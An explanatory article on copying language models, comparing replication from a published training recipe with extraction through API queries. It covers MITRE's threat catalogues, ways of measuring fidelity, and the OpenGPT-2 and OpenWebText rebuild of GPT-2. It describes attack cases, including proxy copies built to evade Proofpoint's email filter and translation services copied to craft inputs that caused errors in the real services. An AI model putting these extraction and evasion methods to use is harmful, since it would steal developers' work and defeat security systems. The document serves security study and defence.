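# Model replication and model extraction: two ways to copy a language model, and how close the copies come

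## Copying a language model, and where the distinction comes from

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses those probabilities to write. The strongest models are expensive to build, and developers often keep them private, so an outsider who wants a similar model has to make a copy. The model being copied is called the *target model* or, in some security papers, the *victim model*. In *model replication*, the outsider uses what the developer has disclosed about the target's training to train a new model the same way. In *model extraction*, the outsider sends questions to the target and builds a copy from its answers. Neither term covers breaking into a server and taking the model file, because that gives the outsider the original.

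In 2020, Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and a group of partners compared the two routes in the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks. Their example of replication was GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. They held that replication generally yields a copy of lower *fidelity* than extraction does, meaning that its outputs, including its mistakes, match the target's less closely. They also suggested that such a copy might be used for *reconnaissance*, which is gathering information about a system to plan a later attack on it. Whether they were right depends on how close each kind of copy comes, which is hard to judge without some idea of what there is to copy.

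### How a language model is made

A *tokenizer*, a small program with a fixed vocabulary, first cuts the text into *tokens*, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. It might split "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness". The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Each token has a number, and the model handles only these numbers.

The developer also chooses an *architecture*, the layout of the calculation that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that could come next. Most current language models use some form of the transformer, a layout from 2017 in which the calculation at each position can use information from all the earlier positions. The architecture determines which numbers the program multiplies and adds, and in what order, but not the values of the *weights*, the adjustable numbers in the calculation.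 The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

To train a language model, a program takes a passage from the data, such as "the cat sat on the", and computes the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the passage continues with "mat", and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.01. The penalty, or *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 4.6. If the probability had been 0.5, the loss would have been only 0.69. The program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It does this for many passages at a time and repeats the step over billions or trillions of tokens. GPT-2's training consisted only of this process. Developers of present-day chat assistants then also train the model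 on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Everything that determines such a run makes up the *training recipe*:

- the data: which texts, after what filtering, in what proportions;
- the tokenizer;
- the architecture, including its size;
- the objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to improve. Predicting the next token is one objective; filling in blanks in the middle of a sentence is another;
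- the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer picks by hand, such as the size of each step, the number of passages per step and the length of the run;
- the random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes the initial weights and the order in which the data arrive.

Developers seldom publish all six. A paper may describe the architecture in full but the data in only a paragraph, and hardly anyone reports the seed. A replicator has to guess the missing details or use substitutes. Even a replicator missing only the seed would end up with different weights, though it would take experiments to find out how much that affects the outputs.

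### Perplexity

The usual score for a language model comes straight out of the training loss. Take a text the model has not seen, of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and let $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at position $i$, given all the tokens before it. The *perplexity* of the model on that text is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

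If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens of a three-token text, the product of the probabilities is 1/64, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so scores from models with different tokenizers aren't directly comparable unless someone rescales them, for instance to a score per word. More importantly here, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, whereas fidelity measures how closely one model matches another. If one model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, and another gives them 1/8 and 1/2, both have a perplexity of 4 on that text even though they disagree about each token.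 Equal perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a copy behaves like its target, though it is decent evidence that the two predict text about equally well.

### What the user of a query interface sees

Most people who use a large commercial model never have its weights. Their software sends queries to the developer's servers through an *API* (application programming interface) and receives responses. MITRE's *Adversarial ML 101*, the primer that accompanies the Threat Matrix, treats this as the standard situation for an attacker, who has no direct access to the training data, no knowledge of the algorithm and no source code.

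A language model responds with text. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. An observer can learn much more from these than from the text alone, which shows only which token was picked and not how likely the others were. Services commonly pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same query can get different answers. They may also put hidden standing instructions before the user's query, in which case the user observes the model and the instructions together and can't easily separate their effects.

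At the other extreme, an attacker has full or "white-box" access and knows the model's architecture and weights. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that later replaced the Threat Matrix, lists this separately from access through an API. Copying a model moves an attacker from API access towards white-box access. Attackers who control the copy can inspect it, run it as often as they like and experiment on it without sending anything to the developer. MITRE calls a model used this way a *proxy model*; "shadow model" and "surrogate model" mean the same.

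Replication starts from a description of how the target model was made and doesn't require querying it, while extraction relies on observing the target's behavior and can be done without knowing how it was made. The same person can use both methods, as one team in the case studies of 2020 did.

### The Threat Matrix of October 2020

Microsoft announced the Threat Matrix on 22 October 2020, naming IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch among 11 contributing organisations; MITRE also lists Airbus and the security firm Deep Instinct. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses had no suitable tools for securing their machine-learning systems. The matrix was meant for security analysts, who watch company networks for intruders, and it follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods, which those analysts already knew. Each column is a tactic, such as reconnaissance or evasion, with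 techniques listed under it.

The primer has a table of nine attacks with one-line definitions, and two of them concern copying. In *model stealing*, an attacker uses careful queries to recover what MITRE calls "a functionally equivalent model with similar fidelity as original model". In *model replication*, the attacker recovers a "functionally equivalent model (but generally with lower fidelity)". The wording seems to be slightly older than the release, since a version of the primer dated 29 September already has it (MITRE, 2020).

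These definitions are loose, since neither includes a way to measure fidelity or a threshold between "similar" and "lower". The definition of stealing specifies a method (queries) and a degree of closeness ("similar"), while the definition of replication specifies only a degree of closeness, qualified by "generally". In the primer, "functionally equivalent" can only mean that the copy does the same job. The phrase has a stricter meaning in CleverHans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, a May 2020 post on a machine-learning security blog, where it refers to a copy that matches the target exactly, which leaves no room for lower fidelity.

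The technique descriptions in MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* use different verbs depending on how an attacker copies a private model. An attacker who gathers datasets similar to the developer's may be able to "replicate" the model's function, while the function can be "stolen" by an attacker with access to an inference API. MITRE counts both outcomes as theft of intellectual property.

MITRE's *Case Studies Page* states the distinction most clearly in its entry on GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, and two researchers rebuilt the full-size model from the public description before OpenAI released it. The entry explicitly describes this as replication, not extraction. It adds that replication generally gives lower fidelity, "perhaps to do reconnaissance", while an extracted model has fidelity comparable to the original's. The entry gives no measurement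 of the GPT-2 copy's fidelity, and the comparison reads as a general remark about replication that MITRE then applied to this case.

For the point about reconnaissance, the note cites another case on the same page, an attack on the email filter of the security company Proofpoint. The researchers collected the scores that Proofpoint's system had given to emails, trained a copy on those scores, and used what they learned from the copy to get messages past the real filter. This is an awkward example because they built the copy from the target's outputs, which makes it an extraction, although MITRE's text describes them as "replicating" the model. The case shows that a copy can help an attacker plan, but not that a copy built from a published recipe can. There is also no figure for how faithful the Proofpoint copy was.

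A third case fits the definitions even less well. Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song, at the University of California, Berkeley, copied commercial translation services, including Google Translate. They read published papers to find similar data and architectures, then queried the services and trained on the translations. MITRE reported that the copy had near-production quality, and that inputs the team designed using it also caused errors in the real services. MITRE labelled this "model replication" as well, although the primer's definition of stealing would have fitted better, because the team relied mainly on queries and the copy's quality was high. By 2020, then, the contributors had drawn a distinction but had not applied it consistently, so readers who see "replication" in these documents have to check what the copier did.

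Purpose doesn't separate replication from extraction any better. Microsoft reported in the announcement that attackers don't steal models for their own sake, and that theft leads to evasion, in which attackers craft inputs that a model gets wrong. On that account, an extracted copy is also a tool for planning attacks. CleverHans had gone further and tied reconnaissance specifically to high fidelity, which is hard to reconcile with MITRE's suggestion about GPT-2.

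### What became of the words in ATLAS

MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* has become ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, according to a notice on the project's front page. The ATLAS website officially launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). ATLAS has grown a good deal since, and its release 2026.07 includes changes from as late as 31 July 2026.

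Three of its entries concern copying, and all three have a creation date of 13 May 2021. The vocabulary therefore changed within seven months of the Threat Matrix.

| ATLAS technique | Training material for the copy | Purpose MITRE gives | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts | Data, architectures and pre-trained models that resemble the target's | Developing attacks that need more access than the attacker has; checking attacks without touching the target | Replication |
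| Train Proxy via Replication | The target's answers to repeated queries | Crafting inputs that mislead the target or swamp its operators with false alarms | Extraction |
| Extract AI Model | The target's answers to repeated queries | Avoiding fees per query; theft of intellectual property | Extraction |

The GPT-2 case now falls under MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts*. The name used to have "ML" in place of "AI", as in the copy of the older catalogue at MISP, a platform for sharing threat information. MITRE now uses the word "replication" for the other route. In *Train Proxy via Replication*, the attacker repeatedly queries the target, stores the answers as a dataset and trains a separate model to reproduce them. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes the same procedure in almost the same words. The two differ in motive, so MITRE lists proxy training under the preparation of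 attacks and extraction under the removal of private information. An analyst who sees only a stream of queries would have trouble telling which was under way.

The definitions no longer mention fidelity, and the descriptions that still mention it now associate it with replication. In the primer, replication produced a less faithful copy, but in ATLAS, MITRE calls a replicated model valuable when it "closely mimics" the target. The entry on the translation services now credits the researchers with "replicating the model with high fidelity", which nearly contradicts the 2020 definition.

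MITRE also rewrote the GPT-2 entry. It removed the contrast with extraction, the remark about lower fidelity and the suggestion of reconnaissance, and added a warning that a capable wrongdoer could have rebuilt GPT-2 and used it for harm before defenders were ready. That warning would hold even if the copy's outputs never matched those of OpenAI's model word for word, because it concerns having the capability at all. MITRE also says that the copy "functionally replicates" GPT-2, with similar performance on most datasets. This does not refute the old remark about fidelity, because a copy can perform similarly and still have low fidelity, as the two models with a perplexity of 4 illustrate.

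The original note suggested that an attacker might use the finished copy for reconnaissance. In the ATLAS version of the case, reconnaissance means reading OpenAI's public documentation before any training, and training the copy belongs to a later tactic, "AI Attack Staging". The idea behind the original suggestion remains in the general description of proxies, which attackers can use to develop and test attacks offline.

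MITRE has since also used the term *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's outputs. An ATLAS entry from March 2026, on companies that resell access to AI services, mentions large-scale campaigns to copy models through an API "via distillation". Developers routinely distill their own models, usually to get a small, cheap model out of a large one, and the training step is the same when the outputs come from a competitor's API.

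## Fidelity, accuracy and functional equivalence

A way to measure fidelity already existed when MITRE wrote its definitions. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sorted extraction attacks by how the attacker wants the copy to resemble the target, and gave a formula for each goal. They worked with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. The formulas depend only on the two models' outputs, so they also apply to a copy trained from a published recipe.

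### Three goals for a copy

In this section, $f$ is the target model and $\hat f$ is the copy. For an input $x$, each model returns one probability per class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability, written $\arg\max f(x)$ for the target.

The most demanding goal is *functional equivalence*. The two models must give the same output for every input in $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all possible inputs:

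$$\hat f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

For an image classifier, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static.

*Fidelity* is less strict and depends on two choices. Someone has to pick a distribution $D_F$ over inputs, which fixes which inputs count and how heavily, and a similarity function $S$, which scores a pair of outputs. Fidelity is the expected score:

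$$\text{Fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left[S(\hat f(x), f(x))\right].$$

Jagielski and colleagues scored each input 1 if the two models gave the same answer and 0 if they didn't, so fidelity is the probability that the models agree on an input drawn from $D_F$.

*Task accuracy* compares the copy with the truth. Each input now comes with its correct label $y$, and the pairs follow a distribution $D_A$:

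$$\text{Task accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\right].$$

The formula for accuracy doesn't include the target. In practice, a researcher runs the copy on a few thousand test inputs and counts how many of its answers match the correct labels (accuracy) or the target's answers (fidelity).

A copy can meet one of these goals and miss another. Suppose the task is to separate red crosses from blue dots on a sheet of paper, and the target does it with a straight line that leaves 4 of 20 points on the wrong side. One copy draws its line slightly to the left, with none of the 20 points between the two lines, so it gets the same 4 points wrong. Its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity on these points is 100%, but it isn't functionally equivalent, because the two models would classify a new point between the lines differently. Another copy draws a line that puts all 20 points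 on the correct side, so its accuracy is 100% but its fidelity is 80%. Jagielski and colleagues expected a thief to prefer the more accurate copy, and an attacker doing reconnaissance to prefer the more faithful one.

Accuracy does put limits on fidelity. If the target is right on a share $a$ of the inputs and the copy on a share $b$, both must be right on at least $a + b - 1$ of them, and the two disagree wherever exactly one is right. Therefore

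$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{Fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

One target that Jagielski and colleagues attacked was a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The target was right 95.75% of the time, and a copy they trained using 4,000 of its answers was right 93.29% of the time. Given those two accuracies, the fidelity had to be between 89.0% and 97.5%, and it was measured at 93.99%. Much of a high fidelity score can therefore come from both models being good at the task.

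Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if different companies built them from different data. This makes fixed fidelity thresholds hard to interpret. For example, documentation from the security-testing vendor Dreadnode treats fidelity above about 0.9 as a sign that an attacker has "a functional clone". A better test is whether the copy agrees with the target more often than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would, especially on inputs the target gets wrong.

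The choice of $D_F$ can matter even more. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained a small image classifier, the resulting models agreed on about 93% of ordinary test images but on only about 60% of random noise. Which figure is more relevant depends on the copy's use. The 93% matters for classifying ordinary photographs, but someone looking for strange inputs that break the target may care more about agreement outside ordinary data.

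A single disagreement is enough to show that a copy is not functionally equivalent to the original, but it is hard to establish equivalence by testing. If the two models agree on all of 3,000 random inputs, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than about 0.1% of inputs from that distribution. They could still disagree on a great many inputs, and the bound doesn't apply to other distributions. Equivalence is hard to check even with both sets of weights. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking two neural networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

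"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" dismisses an even stricter standard, identical weights, as a straw man because the outputs can't reveal which weights a network has. Many networks consist of units called neurons that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights and the constant going into such a neuron by 10, and dividing the weights going out of it by 10, leaves the network's outputs the same. So does swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections. An attacker who sees only outputs can at best find one of the many sets of weights that would produce them.

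Attackers can also measure *transferability*, the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside accuracy and fidelity. Transferability depends heavily on how much the attacker may distort the inputs, and in 12 papers that reported it, the largest distortion allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. The paper also reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and finds no measure that all of them reported. Claims about how close copies "generally" come therefore rest on results that are often hard to compare.

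### What the Threat Matrix must have meant

In these terms, the Threat Matrix's definition of replication contradicts itself. A functionally equivalent copy always gives the same output as the original, so its fidelity is perfect for any choice of $D_F$ and $S$ and can't be "lower".

The definition makes sense if we read it loosely, as requiring only that the copy do the same job. Replication then gives a copy whose task accuracy is close to the target's but whose fidelity is generally lower, like the line that put all 20 points on the correct side. Model stealing gives a copy with both similar accuracy and high fidelity.

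Security researchers had used such terms loosely before. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) aimed for an "equivalent or near-equivalent" model, meaning close to 100% agreement with the target on "an input space of interest". That is high fidelity on a chosen set of inputs, which falls short of functional equivalence. MITRE's current entry on extraction is also imprecise. It describes a "functional copy" that mimics the target's "behavior and performance", a phrase that covers both fidelity and accuracy.

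The stricter vocabulary was available to the Threat Matrix's contributors in 2020. MITRE lists among them Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who had co-written both the 2019 paper and the CleverHans post that explains its terms. But the primer was a short introduction for security analysts, and its one-line definitions probably weren't meant to be read this closely.

### Measuring fidelity in a language model

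A language model is also a kind of classifier. Its input is a *context*, the text so far, and its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so the same formulas apply. But the probabilities below the top one matter more for a language model. An image classifier usually gives one answer, whereas a language model often picks its next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and continues. A copy that ranks the same token first as the original may therefore still write quite differently.

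**Top-token agreement** is the share of contexts in which the copy and the target give the highest probability to the same token. It applies the measure that Jagielski and colleagues used to tokens. It is easy to understand, but it treats a near-tie as a complete disagreement. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the copy gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the context scores 0. It also counts full agreement when the target gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the copy ranks that token only slightly above the next. Small rates of disagreement add up over a long answer. If two models always choose their top token and agree 98% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that they write the same 100 tokens is $0.98^{100}$, about 13%.

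**KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the whole distributions. If the target gives token $t$ a probability of $p(t)$ in some context and the copy gives it $q(t)$, the divergence of the copy from the target is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The result is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and researchers usually average it over many contexts. On text written by the target, the copy's average loss per token is higher than the target's own by exactly this amount. Dreadnode recommends the measure for checking whether a copy has learned the target's confidence as well as its answers.

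KL divergence needs the probabilities, which many services don't return, and the two models must share a vocabulary. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result, so the direction has to be stated. The divergence can also be low even when the models differ in rare behavior. Suppose the target gives a certain token a probability of 0.0001, while the copy gives it 0.01 and lowers the probabilities of all other tokens proportionally. The divergence is only about 0.009 nats, yet the copy writes that token a hundred times as often. This may be the most important difference for someone studying rare failures.

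**The perplexity gap** is the difference between the two models' perplexities on the same human-written text. Reports on rebuilt models often use it because it doesn't require comparing the models' outputs directly. As the two models with a perplexity of 4 showed, a gap of zero doesn't mean that the models make similar predictions. The gap can also make a copy look better than it is if the copy was trained on the test text. In *Addendum*, a note on evaluating one GPT-2 rebuild, the developer admitted to letting training and test data mix. The developer then established, with help from OpenAI, that the rebuild was weaker than the original.

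**The benchmark gap** is the difference between two models' scores on a set of questions with known answers. If both models score 80%, the gap is zero, but they may agree on as few as 60% of the questions. If one scores 80% and the other 50%, they must disagree on at least 30%. The same is roughly true of perplexity, where a large gap is good evidence that the copy is unfaithful but a small gap is poor evidence that it is faithful.

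An outsider who sees only the text a service returns can test a copy by counting how often its answers are identical to the target's. The security company Mindgard describes a copy of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, whose answers matched the target's exactly 73% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target repeats its own answers. A target that picks tokens at random won't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so even a perfect copy may score well below 100%.

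### Two copies with the same perplexity

A small example shows how far quality and fidelity can diverge. In one context, suppose only three tokens are possible. Real text continues with A half of the time, with B 40% of the time and with C 10% of the time. The target overestimates A. Copy R and copy E each have their own probabilities:

| | A | B | C | Top token | Perplexity on real text | KL divergence from the target (nats) |
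|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A | – | – |
| Target | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | 2.63 | 0 |
| Copy R | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | B | 2.61 | 0.073 |
| Copy E | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | A | 2.61 | 0.001 |

To get the perplexity of copy R, weight the logarithm of each of its probabilities by how often the token occurs in real text:

$$\exp\bigl(-(0.50 \ln 0.42 + 0.40 \ln 0.48 + 0.10 \ln 0.10)\bigr) \approx 2.61.$$

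The same calculation for copy E also gives about 2.61. On this measure the copies are equally good, and both are slightly better than the target. Their divergence from the target is another matter. For copy R it is

$$0.60 \ln \frac{0.60}{0.42} + 0.30 \ln \frac{0.30}{0.48} + 0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.214 - 0.141 + 0 = 0.073,$$

and for copy E it is about 0.001, some 75 times smaller. Copy R also ranks a different token first.

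Perplexity measures how far a model is from real text, but not in which direction. The target gives A too much probability, and so does copy E, by nearly as much. Copy R gives A too little. R and E are almost equally far from the real frequencies, but only E errs in the same direction as the target. Equal quality is therefore no evidence of fidelity here, and someone who reported only the perplexities could not tell the two copies apart.

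No model can have an average perplexity below 2.57 in this context, because the next token is partly random. If the target and a copy both came very close to that minimum, both would be close to the real frequencies and therefore to each other. But nobody knows exactly what the minimum is for natural language, so a low perplexity is not much evidence that a copy is close to its target.

Changing the test text does separate the copies. In text that the target generates, A, B and C appear with frequencies 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. On that text the target's perplexity is 2.45, copy E's is 2.46 and copy R's is 2.64. With enough of this text, an outsider who has the copies but can't see the target's probabilities could still tell that E is the closer copy. The outsider couldn't calculate either copy's divergence, because they wouldn't know the target's perplexity.

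Counting identical samples works less well. Two independent samples from the target match only 46% of the time ($0.60^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.10^2$). Copy E matches the target 45% of the time and copy R 41%, but a crude copy that always answered A would match 60% of the time, more often than the target matches itself. Exact matching is a much better measure when the target is set to always give its most likely answer.

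### Route and closeness

The Threat Matrix's distinction conflates how someone made the copy (from the recipe or from queries) with how close the copy came to the original. MITRE's two definitions don't clearly cover a faithful copy made from a recipe or a poor copy made from queries, although both are possible.

The clearest case of a faithful copy made from queries is that of a tiny classifier for handwritten digits. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, recovered its weights in 98 minutes by querying it. The classifier had 16,721 weights, against 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence of what is feasible with a large language model. Jagielski and colleagues made a much less faithful copy of their CIFAR-10 target. They trained it in the most straightforward way, using only 250 of the target's answers,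 and it agreed with the target on 53.6% of test images.

Replication can in principle produce a perfect copy because, as CleverHans pointed out, running a completely deterministic training process twice gives two identical models. In practice, an outsider rarely has the whole training recipe. The GPT-2 rebuild in *Addendum* fell short even though its developer had comparable hardware and kept the code as close as possible to OpenAI's paper.

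| | Close to the target | Not close to the target |
|---|---|---|
| **From the recipe** | A developer repeats a fully deterministic training run | A GPT-2 rebuild that predicts text less well than OpenAI's model |
| **From queries** | The digit classifier whose weights Foerster and colleagues recovered | The CIFAR-10 copy trained on 250 answers |

Some copies, like those of the translation services, don't fit either row exactly because the copier uses both published details and queries. Foerster and colleagues cite evidence that a copy trained on a model's answers has higher fidelity when the copier knows the model's architecture. Closeness is also a matter of degree, and it depends on which inputs are tested and how closeness is measured.

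In terms of this grid, the claim that replication "generally" gives lower fidelity is a prediction about which cells most copies will fall in. A fair test would give both copiers similar resources and compare their copies with the target on the same inputs, using the same measure. One experiment by Jagielski and colleagues is close to such a test, although neither copy followed the target's training recipe. The target was an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Jagielski and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same 1.3 million public images, one using the public labels and the other using the target's outputs. They measured top-five fidelity, which is more lenient because it considers the five most likely classes instead of only the first choice. The model trained on the target's outputs scored 96.2%, and the one trained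 on the public labels scored 95.1%. Querying the target therefore raised fidelity by 1.1 percentage points, but most of the agreement came from learning the same task.

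## How GPT-2 was rebuilt from its published description

MITRE's example of replication is OpenGPT-2, a language model that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, trained in August 2019. It had the same size and design as the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI had described but not released. *OpenGPT-2* reports that neither student had worked on language models before. That spring Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had built the weaker copy discussed in *Addendum*. Both attempts started from the same published description, so the difference between them probably lies in how each filled in what the description left out.

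### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI announced four GPT-2 models of increasing size in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released the smallest, along with a paper and code for generating text, but withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared misuse. It released the second model in May and the third in August, before the students published their copy.

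In May OpenAI also released a sample of its training data and a large set of texts that the four models had written, about 250,000 for each model and setting. Some came from the unreleased model, so an outsider could have tried a small extraction by training on them. At GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens per text, 250,000 texts come to at most 256 million tokens, a few percent of what OpenAI trained on. The students don't mention training on these texts in their account, which makes OpenGPT-2 a fairly pure case of replication.

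The paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), describes the architecture in enough detail to rebuild it. The largest model has 48 layers, and each layer works with a list of 1,600 numbers for every position in the text. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A layer in this kind of transformer has about $12d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the length of the list, so a reader can calculate the size of the whole model:

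$$48 \times 12 \times 1600^2 + 50{,}257 \times 1600 + 1024 \times 1600 \approx 1.557 \text{ billion}.$$

The second term counts the entries in a table with one list of numbers per token, and the third counts those in a table with one list per position. About a million other adjustable constants bring the total to 1.558 billion, the figure OpenAI gave later. The paper gives 1.542 billion, but a replicator who followed its description would still have got the size right.

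The training settings were harder to recover. Radford and colleagues reported that each training step used 512 passages. They wrote only that they had tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, by hand for each model. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tuning exactly, because OpenAI had done it on a held-out 5% of WebText, its private training data.

| Part of the recipe | Public by August 2019 | What Gokaslan and Cohen used |
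|---|---|---|
| Data | A short description and a sample | Their own approximation, OpenWebText |
| Tokenizer | Yes, with the smaller models | OpenAI's |
| Architecture | Yes | The same, taken from another model's code |
| Objective | Yes | The same, after a change to that code |
| Hyperparameters | Some, but no learning rates | The other model's, almost unchanged |
| Random seed | No | Their own |

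### A substitute for WebText

Radford and colleagues found that general web crawls contained a lot of unintelligible text, so they used Reddit users' votes as a filter. They collected the 45 million outgoing links on Reddit that had at least 3 "karma", the site's score for how well users received a post. After cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 GB of text. They wrote little about the cleaning except that they removed duplicates and Wikipedia documents and did "some heuristic based cleaning".

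Gokaslan and Cohen started from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts, and took the links with "more than 3 up-votes". Read literally, that excludes links with exactly three up-votes, which OpenAI kept, but the wording may be loose. Gokaslan and Cohen also dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text.

They then extracted the text from each page with Newspaper, a program that separates an article from the menus and advertisements around it. OpenAI had combined Newspaper with a second extractor, Dragnet, so the two datasets could contain different text for the same page. Some pages had presumably also changed or disappeared since OpenAI downloaded them.

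The students used a language classifier to keep only English text. OpenAI's paper doesn't describe such a filter, but *WebText Background*, from the documentation of the successor dataset OpenWebText2, lists removing non-English pages as part of OpenAI's undisclosed cleaning. Like OpenAI, the students removed Wikipedia, because many test sets contain its articles.

The students next removed near-duplicates, such as the same news agency story on several newspapers' websites. They represented each document as its set of *5-grams*, runs of five consecutive units such as words. The similarity of two documents is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. For example, two copies of a 300-word article that differ in ten scattered words have 296 5-grams each. Each changed word alters five of them, so the copies share 246 out of 346, a similarity of 0.71. This is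 above the students' limit of 0.5, so the pair would count as duplicates.

Eight million documents form about 32 trillion pairs, which would take too long to compare. The students instead used *locality-sensitive hashing* to find likely duplicates. In the version that OpenWebText2 describes, a program puts all possible 5-grams in a random order and notes which of a document's 5-grams comes first. The chance that two documents have the same first 5-gram equals their similarity. The program repeats this with many random orders and looks closely only at documents whose first 5-grams often match.

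Finally, the students removed every document shorter than 128 tokens, because these tended to be less coherent. OpenWebText then contained 8,013,769 documents and took up 40 GB, almost exactly the size OpenAI had reported for WebText. The similar size doesn't show that the contents were the same, and Gokaslan and colleagues could not determine whether their filters matched OpenAI's. In its later version of the case, which PromptRiskDB reposts, MITRE credits them with recreating GPT-2's dataset, though "approximating" would be more accurate.

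The students later found one mismatch between their dataset and WebText. The shortest document in OpenAI's published sample of about 260,000 WebText documents had 40 tokens, while the students had set a minimum of 128, counted in a different kind of token from GPT-2's. They had finished their dataset before they could use this information. The mismatch could visibly affect the copy, because a language model learns from its data when a text is likely to end. A model trained only on documents of at least 128 tokens should almost never end a text sooner than that, whereas GPT-2 occasionally would.

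The longest document in the sample had 1,024 tokens, whereas OpenWebText had no maximum length. The students listed this as a second difference, but it may come from the way OpenAI prepared the sample. WebText had 40 GB of text in 8 million documents, or about 5,000 bytes per document. English text typically has four to five bytes per token, so the average document would have at least 1,000 tokens, which is hardly possible if none had more than 1,024. OpenAI probably cut the sampled documents to 1,024 tokens, the most that GPT-2 can process at once.

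OpenWebText became better known than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, people downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Researchers also use it in place of WebText to study GPT-2. For example, *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) uses it to look for passages that GPT-2 copied from its training data. A match in a substitute dataset is good evidence that GPT-2 copied something, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the source may be in WebText but not in OpenWebText.

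### Turning a news generator into GPT-2

The students adapted their training program from the code of Grover, a model that generates news articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, had built Grover to study machine-written disinformation and how to detect it. Grover used GPT-2's architecture and vocabulary, and its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, like OpenAI's, but the students had to change the training objective to match GPT-2's.

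GPT-2's objective is to predict the next token, and it treats a document as one unbroken run of text. A news article has more structure than that. Zellers and colleagues divided it into five fields and wanted a model of the probability of all five together:

$$p(\text{domain}, \text{date}, \text{authors}, \text{headline}, \text{body}).$$

The domain is the website that published the article. A user can give such a model a domain, a date and a headline and get a matching article, or give it an article and get a headline.

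To train for this, Zellers and colleagues randomly split each article's fields into two groups. Within each group the fields keep a standard order, and special markers show where each field starts and ends. They then join the groups into one sequence and train Grover to predict it from left to right. For example, if the domain and headline are in the first group and the date, authors and body are in the second, the sequence is domain, headline, date, authors, body. If the body is in the first group and the headline is in the second, Grover learns to write a headline for a finished article. Five fields can be split in $2^5 = 32$ ways, far fewer than the 120 possible orders, so the model has less to learn.

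Each training step is therefore still next-token prediction with the same loss as in GPT-2, and only the arrangement of the text differs. 35% of the time, Zellers and colleagues dropped everything except the article's body, so that Grover would also learn to write articles without prompting. In those cases, Grover's task was the same as GPT-2's, but restricted to news.

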